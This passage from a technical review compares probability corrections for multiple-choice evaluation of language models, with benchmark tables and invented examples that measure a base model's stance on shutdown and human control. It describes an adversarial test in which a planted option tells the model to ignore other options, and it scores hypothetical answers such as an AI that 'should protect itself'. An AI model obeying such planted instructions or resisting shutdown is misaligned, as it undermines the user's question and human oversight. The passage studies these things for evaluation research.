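| GPT-3 davinci, letters | 87.7% | 98.5% | 48.3% | 21.7% |

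OPT 30B was most accurate when it put almost none of its probability on the listed answers, and no better than chance when it put nearly all of it there. Competition for probability therefore cannot be the main limit on its accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because many base models also have trouble with answer letters. Stronger instruction-tuned models benefited from the list. On MMLU, text-davinci-003's accuracy rose from 47.5% with the question alone to 65.3% with lettered answers listed.

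The effect of PMI also depended on the prompt. When the prompt held only the question, PMI nearly always raised accuracy. On OpenBookQA without worked examples, it raised davinci's accuracy from 33.6% to 57.8%. When the prompt listed the options, PMI often lowered accuracy, probably because the two log-likelihoods came from mismatched prompts. The first prompt contained the answer, while the second was a bare premise such as "The correct answer is:". The model can easily copy a rare phrase that is in the prompt, so subtracting the phrase's low log-likelihood after the bare premise raises its score too much. Wiegreffe and colleagues also tried listing the options in the premise, but that version did even worse.

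They advise testing base models with the question alone and a correction such as PMI, and instruction-tuned models with lettered options and no correction. This fits their accuracy results, but it tests base models in the format where the option mass is lowest and the bound is least informative.

### What else PMI removes

Wiegreffe and colleagues also object to PMI on theoretical grounds. They see no general reason why the option with the highest PMI should be the one whose wordings have the most probability in total. Splitting the probability of an answer into two factors shows why:

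P(a | x) = P(idea | x) × P(this wording | idea, x)

The second factor is the share of the idea's probability that goes to the listed wording. If "Whirlpool bath" gets one thousandth of the probability for baths both after the question and after the premise, that factor cancels in the PMI score and the wording penalty disappears. What remains is

log P(idea | x) − log P(idea | domain premise)

The log probability of an idea is log P(idea | x) alone, whereas PMI also subtracts how common the idea and its wording are in general. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this as a new competition among the many questions that share an answer. An answer that fits many questions gets an artificially low score.

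Whether that is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A general lean toward "Yes" is weak evidence of a model's attitude to shutdown, so removing it seems right. But if a model gives cautious answers a high probability after almost any question about what a machine should do, that caution may be part of the attitude under study. PMI would remove it if the domain premise also made cautious answers more probable.

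### Answer-level calibration: subtracting part of the prior

Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, reached the PMI formula by a different route. If the question says nothing, all options should score the same, and subtracting each option's log-likelihood after a neutral prompt guarantees this. Kumar argues that subtracting all of it is too much, because a model with an informative question in front of it may rely less on its general preferences. The method therefore scales the subtraction:

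score of a = log P(a | x) − g × log P(a | neutral prompt)

The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and measures how similar the model's next-token predictions are after the two prompts. If the predictions are identical, g is 1 and every option scores zero, and if they have nothing in common, g is 0 and the score is the raw log-likelihood. One version of g is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of token probabilities. Another is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, found by multiplying each token's two probabilities, taking the square root and adding up the results.

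Kumar tested both on GPT-2 XL, a base model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the Bhattacharyya version in the last column. PIQA tests practical know-how, SWAG is the predecessor of HellaSwag, and SocialIQA covers social situations.

| Benchmark | Raw | Per token | PMI | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 37.2 | 33.8 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| SocialIQA | 40.5 | 41.4 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
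| PIQA | 70.7 | 71.3 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| SWAG | 49.3 | 65.4 | 57.0 | 59.2 |

Scaling kept PMI's gain on CommonsenseQA and avoided its large loss on PIQA. To see where the loss came from, Kumar split the 1,838 PIQA questions by whether the right answer was already the more probable one after the neutral prompt, as it was for 1,195 of them. Raw scoring got 94% of those right but only 27% of the rest. PMI got 54% and 71%, reversing the bias. The scaled score got 81% and 52%, a smaller gap than with raw scoring, but it still favored answers that were more probable after the neutral prompt.

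Kumar's results on length also bear on the over-correction that Oostermeijer found. On SocialIQA questions whose right answer was the shortest option, raw scoring got 69% right, per-token scoring 11% and the scaled score 38%. When the right answer was the longest, the figures were 15%, 78% and 53%. The scaled score's accuracy varied far less with answer length than that of the other two, even though it doesn't use token counts.

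In a stance study, the size of g can determine the result. In Example 1, suppose the domain premise gives "Yes" a log-likelihood of −4.0 and "No, it should protect itself" −14.5. The difference between their scores is 11 − 10.5g, so the share of "Yes" is 99.7% when g is 0.5, 82% when g is 0.9 and 62% when g is 1. Kumar's formulas set g from the model's own predictions, so the researcher cannot tune it to get a preferred answer. But the two formulas can give different values, and benchmark accuracy is the only evidence for choosing one over the other.

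### Dividing by the prior

In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho, So and Lee (2025) measure how many of a model's answers depend mainly on the options and how many on the question. They take the model's two highest-scoring options and split the gap between their scores into the part that remains when they delete the question and the part that the question adds. If the first part is larger, they call the decision choice-sensitive.

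In tests of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, about 50% to 60% of decisions were choice-sensitive in the cloze format, and about 20% to 40% were when the prompt listed the options. Dividing by length did not reduce these figures. Base models were more choice-sensitive than their instruction-tuned versions in every comparison but one, so the problem is largest for stance research on base models.

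Their replacement score is the normalized probability shift by the question (NPSQ):

NPSQ of a = [log P(a | x) − log P(a | no question)] ÷ [−log P(a | no question)]

The numerator is a PMI score, and the denominator is its maximum possible value, since log P(a | x) cannot exceed zero. NPSQ is therefore the fraction of an answer's prior improbability that the question removes, a fraction that length normalization can only estimate.

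Cho and colleagues then replaced one wrong option in each question with irrelevant text. On HellaSwag in the cloze format, they used the greeting "Hello, everyone." Under raw scoring, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose it on 93% of questions, and its accuracy fell by 54 points. To target length-normalized scoring, they used a longer greeting with several predictable sentences of thanks. That scoring method selected it on 41% of ARC-Challenge questions. NPSQ selected the greetings on fewer than 0.2% of questions.

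In the lettered format, they planted an option containing an instruction to ignore the other options and choose a particular letter. On MMLU, 27% of predictions moved to it under the ordinary score and 10% under NPSQ. NPSQ is less stable here because the planted text is in the prompt and can affect the scores of all the letters.

NPSQ gave higher accuracy than the usual scores in the cloze format and slightly lower accuracy when the prompt listed the options. Cho and colleagues attribute this to how often choice-sensitive decisions were right. On MMLU in the cloze format, these decisions were wrong on 36% of all questions and right on 16%. When the prompt listed the options with letters, they were wrong on 10% and right on 14%, so removing the influence of the options also removed some correct answers.

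The greeting experiment is strong evidence against using raw or length-normalized scores when one option is a stock phrase. It is weaker evidence for NPSQ, because Cho and colleagues did not include plain PMI in the comparison. PMI also subtracts the prior probability of a greeting and might have done equally well.

### Example 1 under each correction

The premise log-likelihoods are −4.0 for "Yes" and −14.5 for "No, it should protect itself", so their PMI scores are −3.0 + 4.0 = 1.0 and −14.0 + 14.5 = 0.5. The table lists these with the earlier results, using the same conversion from score differences to shares.

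| Scoring rule | Score of "Yes" | Score of "No, it should protect itself" | Option share of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −3.0 | −14.0 | 99.998% |
| Per token | −3.00 | −2.33 | 34% |
| Per character | −1.00 | −0.50 | 38% |
| Scaled PMI, g = 0.9 | 0.60 | −0.95 | 82% |
| PMI | 1.0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| NPSQ | 0.25 | 0.03 | 55% |

PMI suggests only moderate acceptance of shutdown. The raw gap between the two answers was 11, but 10.5 of that was already there after the premise, and the question added only 0.5. By Cho and colleagues' definition, the raw preference for "Yes" is choice-sensitive.

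The 62% means that the question multiplied the probability of "Yes" by about 2.7 and that of the other answer by about 1.6. It is not the probability that the model will say "Yes". PMI doesn't change the model's probabilities, so whether PMI predicts what a model writes is a separate question.

The PMI result also depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If the premise made "Yes" 1.65 times as probable as assumed, the two answers would tie. The next table changes only the domain premise and keeps the scores after the question the same. All figures are invented.

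| Domain premise | "Yes" after premise | "No, it should protect itself" after premise | PMI share of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | −4.0 | −14.5 | 62% |
| "Yes or no? Answer:" | −2.5 | −14.5 | 27% |
| "A question about AI. Answer:" | −4.0 | −12.5 | 92% |

The second premise makes "Yes" more probable before the question, which lowers the PMI of "Yes" and reverses the measured stance. The third makes talk of self-protection more probable, which lowers the PMI of the refusal. Each premise is defensible because each defines a different background. "Yes or no? Answer:" corrects for how common "Yes" is among yes-or-no replies, while "A question about AI. Answer:" removes whatever the model associates with AI in general, which may include part of the stance.

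On a benchmark, a researcher can choose the premise that gives the best accuracy on development questions, as OpenAI did when deciding where to use PMI. Without an answer key, it is safer to choose several reasonable premises before seeing any scores and report the result for each. Here the results would range from 27% to 92%, which is too wide a range to support a claim about whether the model accepts shutdown.

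## Choosing a correction for base-model benchmarks

When a benchmark has an answer key, developers can choose a correction by testing which one produces the most correct answers, or the scores that best track a model's progress during training.

### Why published scores for one model disagree

*OLMES*, from the Allen Institute for AI, collects ARC-Challenge scores that different sources published for the same base models. The scores below come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the Llama 2, Mistral 7B and OLMo papers, the Llama 3 model card, and OLMES's own runs. "Examples" is the number of worked examples in the prompt.

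| Source | Examples | Format | Correction | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | probably cloze | not stated | 43.2 | 48.8 |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | cloze | characters | 45.9 | 49.4 |
| OLMo paper | 0 | cloze | PMI | 48.5 | – |
| Leaderboard | 25 | cloze | characters | 53.1 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | lettered | none | 53.7 | 67.6 |
| OLMES, 7B | 5 | cloze | PMI | 54.2 | – |
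| OLMES, 13B | 5 | lettered | none | – | 67.3 |

The scores for the 13B model span almost 19 points. Comparisons between models also depend on the source. On the leaderboard, Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B are nearly level, at 59.4% and 60.2%. On the Llama 3 model card, Llama 3 8B leads by 11 points.

Format, correction and number of examples all vary in this table. The standard's own runs always use five examples, which makes it possible to separate the effects of format and correction.

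| Scoring, with five examples | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze, no correction | 48.4 | 52.4 |
| Cloze, per token | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| Cloze, per character | 52.0 | 57.1 |
| Cloze, PMI | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| Lettered | 52.6 | 67.3 |

The choice of correction changes each model's score by about 5 or 6 points. Switching from the best cloze score to letters adds 10 points for the 13B model but hardly changes the 7B model's score. The number of examples probably matters as much as the format. When cloze scores are divided by character count, the published results are 7 points higher for the 7B model and 10 points higher for the 13B model with 25 examples than with none, although other prompt details may also differ.

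The effect of format depends on the model's capability. OLMo-7B-0424 scored at chance on lettered MMLU questions until about 400 billion tokens into training, after which its lettered score overtook its cloze score. Llama 3 70B gets 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% in the cloze format. Under the standard, evaluators therefore run both formats and report the higher score, so the correction affects the reported result only when the cloze score is higher.

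Taking the higher score may be unfair. Hugging Face ran three programs for scoring MMLU on the same models. The benchmark's original program compares the probabilities of the four letters, and gave LLaMA-65B 63.6% and Falcon-40B 55.8%. An early version of EleutherAI's program scored each letter together with its answer text, which put Falcon ahead by 52.7% to 48.8%. Hugging Face considered preferring the program with the highest average score because it would reveal the most ability, but cautioned that comparing only the listed letters rules out every other reply, which may help weak models too much.

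### How OLMES assigns a correction to each benchmark

To choose among the cloze corrections, the standard's developers tested 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | None | Per token | Per character | PMI | OLMES choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 | PMI |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 68.4 | PMI |
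| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 | PMI |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 70.0 | characters |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 | characters |
| MMLU | 39.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 42.2 | characters |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 | characters |
| SocialIQA | 51.5 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 53.0 | characters |
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 70.5 | none |

*OLMES* bases most of these choices, but not all, on accuracy. On MMLU, PMI and division by characters tie, and *OLMES* uses characters because PMI needs extra computation. On BoolQ, dividing by characters gives slightly higher accuracy, but *OLMES* treats the gain as an accident of the extra letter in "yes". It also rejects PMI there, arguing that a model should be able to produce such common words without help.

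WinoGrande, the tenth benchmark, needs no correction. As in the reversed COPA test, the model scores identical text for both options, so no correction changes the choice. For example, one item says that John moved a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, and the model scores "is small" once after "The garage" and once after "The backyard".

On average, the assigned correction is within about 1 point of the best one for each model. *Dual-objective Language Models* uses the same assignments for the eight benchmarks needing correction that it shares with OLMES. But the results don't support a general rule for new questions. As in Holtzman and colleagues' tests, PMI does best on ARC-Challenge and worst on ARC-Easy, though both contain school science questions.

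The best correction also changes as models improve. On MMLU, PMI was best for most of the weaker models, and division by characters was best for the five strongest. On ARC-Challenge, PMI scored 3 points higher than division by characters for Pythia-1B but 1.3 points lower for Llama 3 8B. On OpenBookQA, however, PMI was still 12 points ahead of the next best correction for Llama 3 70B.

*OLMES* also disputes EleutherAI's case against dividing by tokens. It argues that a correction only has to rank the options for one question and one model, so it shouldn't matter that another model splits the text differently. This argument is good for accuracy but weaker for option shares, which even small details affect. For example, *OLMES* counts the space before an answer as a character, which would raise the per-character share of "Yes" in Example 1 from 38% to 43%.

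### Choosing by training signal

The correction that gives the highest accuracy isn't necessarily the best at showing which of two models is better. Developers need to make this comparison early in training, when they train small models on several candidate text datasets and use the scores to choose a dataset for a large model.

For *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* (2024), Hugging Face trained 49 small models and checked whether scores on 185 tasks rose during training, exceeded chance, varied little between repeated runs and ranked models consistently. No scoring rule was always best, and the one with the steadiest improvement was sometimes noisier than another. *FineWeb2* (2025), the dataset that came out of this work, mostly divides by token count, since all its models share a tokenizer, and uses PMI for harder tasks. For one translated version of ARC, it uses PMI in French and Russian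 but token count in Hindi.

Qian and colleagues used three of these checks to compare whole evaluation setups, including the correction, the format, the number of examples and the way of computing a final score. They tested 26 existing base models, each with 2 billion parameters, that differed only in their training text, which was in Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. They scored 11 checkpoints (saved versions) of each model on the tasks in its language, with 80 tasks across the four languages.

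The first test, monotonicity, measures whether scores improve steadily with training. It uses the Spearman rank correlation between the amount of training and the score, which equals 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than the one before.

The second, non-randomness, measures separation from chance:

non-randomness = (best final score − chance score) ÷ noise

The noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last five checkpoints, averaged across models. If the best model scores 40%, random guessing scores 25%, and the noise is 1.5 points, non-randomness is (40 − 25) / 1.5 = 10.

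The third, ranking consistency, measures whether models keep the same order from one checkpoint to the next during the second half of training. It uses Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, which ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for fully reversed ones.

Qian and colleagues then compared pairs of setups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each option did better. Division by characters won 55% of its comparisons across the three tests, a narrow lead. Each test favoured a different option:

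- Division by characters tracked training best, with a win rate of 64%.
- PMI separated models from chance best, at 66%, but won only 18% of comparisons on tracking training.
- Uncorrected scores gave the most stable rankings, at 57%.

Other choices mattered more. The cloze format won 76% of its comparisons, and answer probability, which uses the probability of the right answer without comparing it with the probabilities of the wrong ones, won 93%.

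The case for dividing by characters is weaker than the paper's overall recommendation suggests. In Finnish, French and Spanish, the best metric, answer probability, was available only with division by characters, so any complete setup that used it had to use that correction too. The 55% figure avoids this problem because it comes from comparing matched pairs. The evidence on PMI comes mainly from Finnish and Norwegian, since none of the French tasks and only 5 of the 11 Spanish multiple-choice tasks had PMI scores.

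Some of the separation from chance may also come from how the scores are calculated. Qian and colleagues set the chance level for answer probability at zero, but dividing a log-likelihood by the number of characters before exponentiating it produces a large number even for an improbable answer. "No, it should protect itself" in Example 1 has a probability below one in a million and a per-character value of 0.61. Under PMI, a model that ignored the question would get a value of 1. Qian and colleagues give a similar warning about taking the best score over several prompts, which widens the gap from chance even for a model that is guessing.

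In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) show that a score can be useful for choosing training text without measuring which answer a model favours. They trained models on 25 collections of text and checked whether small models' scores ranked the collections in the same order as the scores of models with 1 billion parameters. The larger models' ranking was based on cloze accuracy with the OLMES corrections. On five of the ten benchmarks, small models' raw answer probabilities predicted that ranking better than their accuracy did, whether the probability was that of the right answer or the total for all the options. The total needs no answer key, but it does not show which option a model favours.

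### Larger models and a reversed ranking

Qian and colleagues repeated the tests on three larger base models, OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B. Division by characters remained the preferred correction, but PMI's win rate on separation from chance fell from 66% to 17%. This fits the OLMES results on MMLU, where PMI mostly suited weaker models. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only three models and they also differ in design and training data. The lettered format's win rate rose from 20% to 38%, still below the cloze format's 61%.

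For six of the small Norwegian models, two setups ranked the training texts in largely opposite orders, with 12 of the 15 possible pairs swapping places (Kendall's τ = −0.6). MADLAD-400, a web collection, came first under one setup and last under the other, while two collections of machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top.

| Choice | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | cloze | lettered |
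| Correction | none | characters |
| Final score | accuracy | answer probability |
| Rescaling of task scores | relative to chance | relative to the average and spread |
| Averaging | by task category | over all tasks |

The setups differ in five ways, so the reversal can't be attributed to normalization. In setup B, dividing by characters cannot change which answer wins, because the scored answers are single letters of equal length. Setup B also uses the lettered format, which small models handle badly. The result is good evidence that switching the whole setup can change a development decision, but it doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

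### Which criteria work for stance questions

Neither accuracy nor steady improvement helps in choosing a correction for a question about shutdown. With more training, a base model might come to favour accepting shutdown, resisting it or neither. A steady trend would be a finding about the model, and the lack of one would not be evidence against the correction.

Separation from chance would be a misleading criterion for choosing a correction. Chance for two options is 50%, which may also be the correct result if the model has no preference. Choosing the correction that moves the result furthest from 50% would reward extreme scores. In Example 1, it would select the raw sum, which gives "Yes" 99.998%.

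Stable rankings can still be useful. If one base model favours accepting shutdown more than another at one checkpoint, the order should usually hold at the next, unless training has changed these tendencies. Low noise between neighbouring checkpoints is desirable for the same reason. But a bias can also be stable, since a penalty on long answers affects every checkpoint. Uncorrected scores gave the most consistent rankings in Qian and colleagues' small models. Erratic results therefore count against a correction, but stability isn't enough to show that a correction is right.

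Some of the reasoning behind OLMES also applies here, because it depends only on the form of the answers, such as whether they are single tokens or unusually worded. A researcher could copy WinoGrande's design by scoring the words "is doing the right thing" after "An AI that accepts being shut down" and after "An AI that resists being shut down". Because the scored words are the same in both cases, their length and commonness would not affect the comparison, although praise might still follow one opening more often than the other.

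The researcher could also test a correction on factual questions, which have known answers. These questions should have the same kinds of answers as the stance questions, such as a bare "Yes" and a longer "No", with each kind correct equally often. A correction that still favoured short answers on them would be a poor choice for the question about shutdown. This is a reasonable check for length bias but is less useful for common wording, since a model may give high probability to different phrases after a factual question than after a question about AI. Results also differed between ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, so a correction that works on one set of questions may not work on another.

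## Contextual calibration: dividing by the answer to an empty question

When the scored answers are single letters or the words "Yes" and "No", length matters little and the main concern is bias toward one label. Contextual calibration measures this bias by replacing the question with a content-free input, such as "N/A", and recording each option's probability. It then divides each option's probability given the real question by this baseline, much as PMI divides by an answer's probability after a generic premise.

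### How a prompt tilts the answers

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) proposed the method for prompts that contain worked examples. They gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled film reviews from SST-2 and asked it to classify new ones. Changing only the order of the four reviews moved its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

GPT-3 tended to predict the label that appeared most often in the prompt's examples, and had an even stronger tendency to predict the label that came last. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. It was also biased toward words common in ordinary text. On a balanced set of articles with 14 topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

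These biases usually shifted the scores of all inputs in the same direction. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability even for many negative reviews, so the usual threshold of 50% produced many errors. The model could still tell the reviews apart, and a threshold of 68% would have given 94% accuracy with the same probabilities.

### The calculation

Finding the best threshold requires labelled data, which contextual calibration is designed to avoid. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the prompt labels "Subpar acting." as Negative and "Beautiful film." as Positive, then leaves a space for a third review. With "N/A" in that space, GPT-3 assigns a probability of 61.8% to "Positive" and 38.2% to "Negative". An input with no content should give each label 50%, so the excess must come from the prompt and the model's biases.

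The correction divides by these baseline shares:

calibrated score of a = P(a | x) ÷ P(a | content-free input)

In the paper's notation, p is the list of option shares, and the new scores are Wp + b. W is a diagonal matrix, so it multiplies each share by its own number. Its diagonal entries are 1 ÷ 0.618 = 1.62 and 1 ÷ 0.382 = 2.62, and b is zero. W gives both labels a score of 1 when applied to the baseline.

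Suppose the model assigns "Positive" a probability of 58% for a real review. The calibrated scores are 0.58 × 1.62 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42 × 2.62 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the choice switches to "Negative". With two options, the division moves the threshold for choosing "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the baseline over three inputs: "N/A", an empty string, and "[MASK]", the marker that some other language models use for a hidden word. A new baseline is needed whenever the examples, their order or the format changes, but one baseline works for every question asked with the same prompt.

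### Results on GPT-3

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after calibration. For prompts with worked examples, the figure after ± is the standard deviation over five sets of examples. AGNews and DBPedia are topic-classification tests, and CB tests whether one statement follows from another.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 size | Worked examples | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 175B | 0 | 43.9 | 73.9 |
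| DBPedia | 175B | 0 | 22.0 | 59.7 |
| AGNews | 175B | 4 | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| CB | 175B | 4 | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |
| SST-2 | 2.7B | 8 | 54.0 ± 4.3 | 82.0 ± 5.5 |
| SST-2 | 175B | 8 | 95.6 ± 1.0 | 95.3 ± 0.7 |

The gains were large where GPT-3 did badly and disappeared where it was already right about 95% of the time. In most cases, calibration also made results vary less between sets of examples. These results come from 2020-era models, but they explain why the method became a standard comparison for later methods.

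Zhao and colleagues also varied the content-free input, using SST-2 with one worked example and AGNews with none.

| Content-free input | SST-2 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| Empty string | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| Average of the three standard inputs | 79.0 | 66.5 |
| A string of random letters | 79.3 | 64.5 |
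| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |

Every input beat the uncalibrated scores, so many choices are good enough for improving accuracy. But the inputs must give different estimates of the bias, because their accuracies differed. On a benchmark this lowers accuracy by a few points, but on a stance question it changes the reported share, as the choice of domain premise does with PMI.

### Example 2 after calibration

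In Example 2, the raw share of "accept" was 0.70 when it was option A and 0.40 when it was option B. Suppose the model gives A 0.65 and B 0.35 when the question is empty.

With "accept" as A, the calibrated scores are 0.70 ÷ 0.65 = 1.077 for "accept" and 0.30 ÷ 0.35 = 0.857 for "refuse". Rescaling them to sum to one gives "accept" a share of 0.557. With "accept" as B, the scores are 0.40 ÷ 0.35 = 1.143 and 0.60 ÷ 0.65 = 0.923, which gives "accept" a share of 0.553. The gap between the two orders falls from 30 points to 0.4, and both now suggest a slight preference for accepting shutdown.

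The agreement depends on the baseline being right.

| Share of A after an empty question | "accept" as A | "accept" as B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no correction) | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 0.60 | 0.609 | 0.500 |
| 0.65 | 0.557 | 0.553 |
| 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.609 |

A baseline of 0.70 overcorrects, so the model seems more likely to choose accepting shutdown when that option comes second. Running the question with the options in both orders is therefore a useful check on whether the empty input gives a good baseline, and it doesn't require an answer key.

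The baseline also depends on which parts of the prompt the researcher empties. If "N/A" replaces the question but the options "accept" and "refuse" stay in the prompt, the baseline can include a preference between those two words, and dividing by the baseline removes that preference. The single baseline of 0.65 in the example assumes that the option texts were emptied too.

### From a top option to a share

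Zhao and colleagues needed only the top option, but formulas that pick the same option can give very different shares. Their general formula passes the calibrated scores through a softmax, which exponentiates each score before rescaling. For Example 2 this gives 0.555 in both orders, close to the figures above. If the raw share of A were 0.99, however, plain rescaling of the calibrated scores would give 0.98, while the softmax would give 0.82. With this baseline, the softmax share of A cannot exceed 0.823, even when the raw share is 1.

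"Calibrate Before Use" also reports subtracting the baseline probabilities instead of dividing by them, which worked better when the model generated answers from its full vocabulary. With two options, subtraction picks the same winner as division, but in this example it gives scores of 0.05 and −0.05, which are not probabilities. Division followed by plain rescaling is the best choice for stance work because it shifts the difference between the two log-likelihoods by the same amount for every question and doesn't shrink strong preferences.

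*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to answers of several tokens by combining it with length normalization. Its procedure, *Normalized Contextual Calibration*, takes the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and divides it by the same quantity for a content-free input. The log of this ratio is the answer's PMI score divided by its number of tokens. If the empty input gave the answers of Example 1 the same log-likelihoods as the premise "Answer:", "Yes" would keep its score of 1.0, the six-token refusal would drop from 0.5 to 0.08, and the share of "Yes" would rise from 62% to 71%. Dividing by the number of tokens reintroduces a penalty on length, because what the question adds to a long answer's log-likelihood now counts for less.

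### When "N/A" is not neutral

Some prompts have two input slots. QNLI, for example, asks whether a sentence answers a question. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan et al., 2023) points out that putting "N/A" in both slots makes the two texts identical, so the model may well favor "entailment". Real inputs don't produce this lean, so dividing by the baseline biases their predictions away from "entailment".

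On QNLI, contextual calibration cut the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%. Replacing "N/A" with random words from the same kind of text raised accuracy only to 65.6%. The larger PaLM 2-L, however, gained 5 points on QNLI from ordinary contextual calibration.

Zhou and colleagues replace the empty question with real ones. Their method, batch calibration, averages each option's score over a batch of test questions and subtracts that average:

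corrected score of a = log P(a | x) − average of log P(a | xᵢ) over the questions xᵢ in the batch

This needs no labels or extra runs, and about ten questions were enough for a good estimate. Average accuracy over 13 language tasks was as follows.

| Model | Raw | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 66.2 | 62.4 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.2 | 77.8 | 81.1 |

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) expresses these methods as one rule. With two labels, each method picks the positive label when its log-probability exceeds the negative label's by more than a reference point c. Contextual calibration takes c from an empty input, the random-word method takes it from random words, and batch calibration takes it from the average test question. The paper treats batch calibration as a way to locate the bias, not as a fix to deploy.

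A researcher can also remove only part of the average. Zhou and colleagues chose the fraction using labelled examples, which raised average accuracy on PaLM 2-S by one point. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that scores fixed lists of options and divides by the average raised to the power 0.75. The developers chose that value by checking 230 combinations of model and question against right answers, which a stance study doesn't have.

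### A balanced, labelled sample

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, also subtract an average, but they take it from a separate set of about 100 questions in which each option is correct equally often. They reason that an unbiased model should give the options equal average log-probabilities over such a set, so any difference is bias. Balancing the set requires the answer key.

They compared the three methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts with two worked examples. The table shows the base model's raw accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points under each correction. The first four tests consist of yes-or-no questions, and the MMLU questions have four lettered options.

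| Test | Raw | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| bAbI (reading) | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| COMPS (properties of things) | 79.0 | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 |
| EWoK (everyday situations) | 65.9 | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 52.5 | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
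| MMLU, science and engineering | 52.1 | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 68.3 | −9.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

Contextual calibration helped on every yes-or-no test but badly hurt performance on lettered questions. It also increased letter bias, which Bhatt and Ivanova measure as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's answer frequencies and equal frequencies. On the social science questions, bias rose from 0.038, which is almost none, to 0.386, the score of a model that chooses one letter 64% of the time and splits the rest evenly. The instruction-tuned version lost at most 1.7 points on MMLU, so this correction is riskier for base models.

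A plausible reason is that a lettered prompt with no content is very different from one with four options, so the letter a base model favours on the empty prompt may have little to do with the one it favours on the real question. Whatever the cause, the same problem could occur in Example 2, which also puts a lettered question to a base model. The invented baseline of 0.65 brought the results for the two orders closer together, but a real baseline could have moved them further apart.

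### Corrections seldom transfer

A stance question cannot be part of a balanced, labelled set, so one workaround is to measure the model's lean on factual yes-or-no questions and subtract it from the model's answer to the stance question. Bhatt and Ivanova tested how well corrections transfer in this way. They applied a correction estimated under one condition to another, and counted a success if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction from a correction made for the target condition.

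| What changed | Pairs tested | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9% |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10.4% |

The conditions were favourable because corrections moved only between models of the same family and between datasets with the same kind of answer. The 80% threshold is demanding, and corrections from another dataset still raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average. But a correction from arithmetic questions is unlikely to work well for a question about shutdown, and one from a different model or prompt is even less likely to.

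### Erasing a real lean

Batch calibration avoids borrowing because it can use the stance questions themselves. The trouble is what the average then contains.

**Example 3 (invented).** A researcher asks a base model five yes-or-no questions about human control of AI, all worded so that "Yes" means accepting control. The log-odds (the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No") average 2.0 across the five questions.

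| Should an AI let people … | Log-odds | Share of "Yes" | After subtracting 2.0 | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pause it overnight? | 3.0 | 95% | 1.0 | 73% |
| monitor its work? | 2.5 | 92% | 0.5 | 62% |
| retrain it? | 2.0 | 88% | 0.0 | 50% |
| replace it with a newer model? | 1.5 | 82% | −0.5 | 38% |
| shut it down for good? | 1.0 | 73% | −1.0 | 27% |

The model appears to accept every form of control under the raw scores, but after correction it appears evenly divided and resistant to permanent shutdown. The corrected log-odds would average zero for any model, even one that truly accepts everything. The correction preserves the ranking of the questions, so a study could still report that the model accepts a pause more readily than replacement, but not whether it accepts control or accepts it more than another model does.

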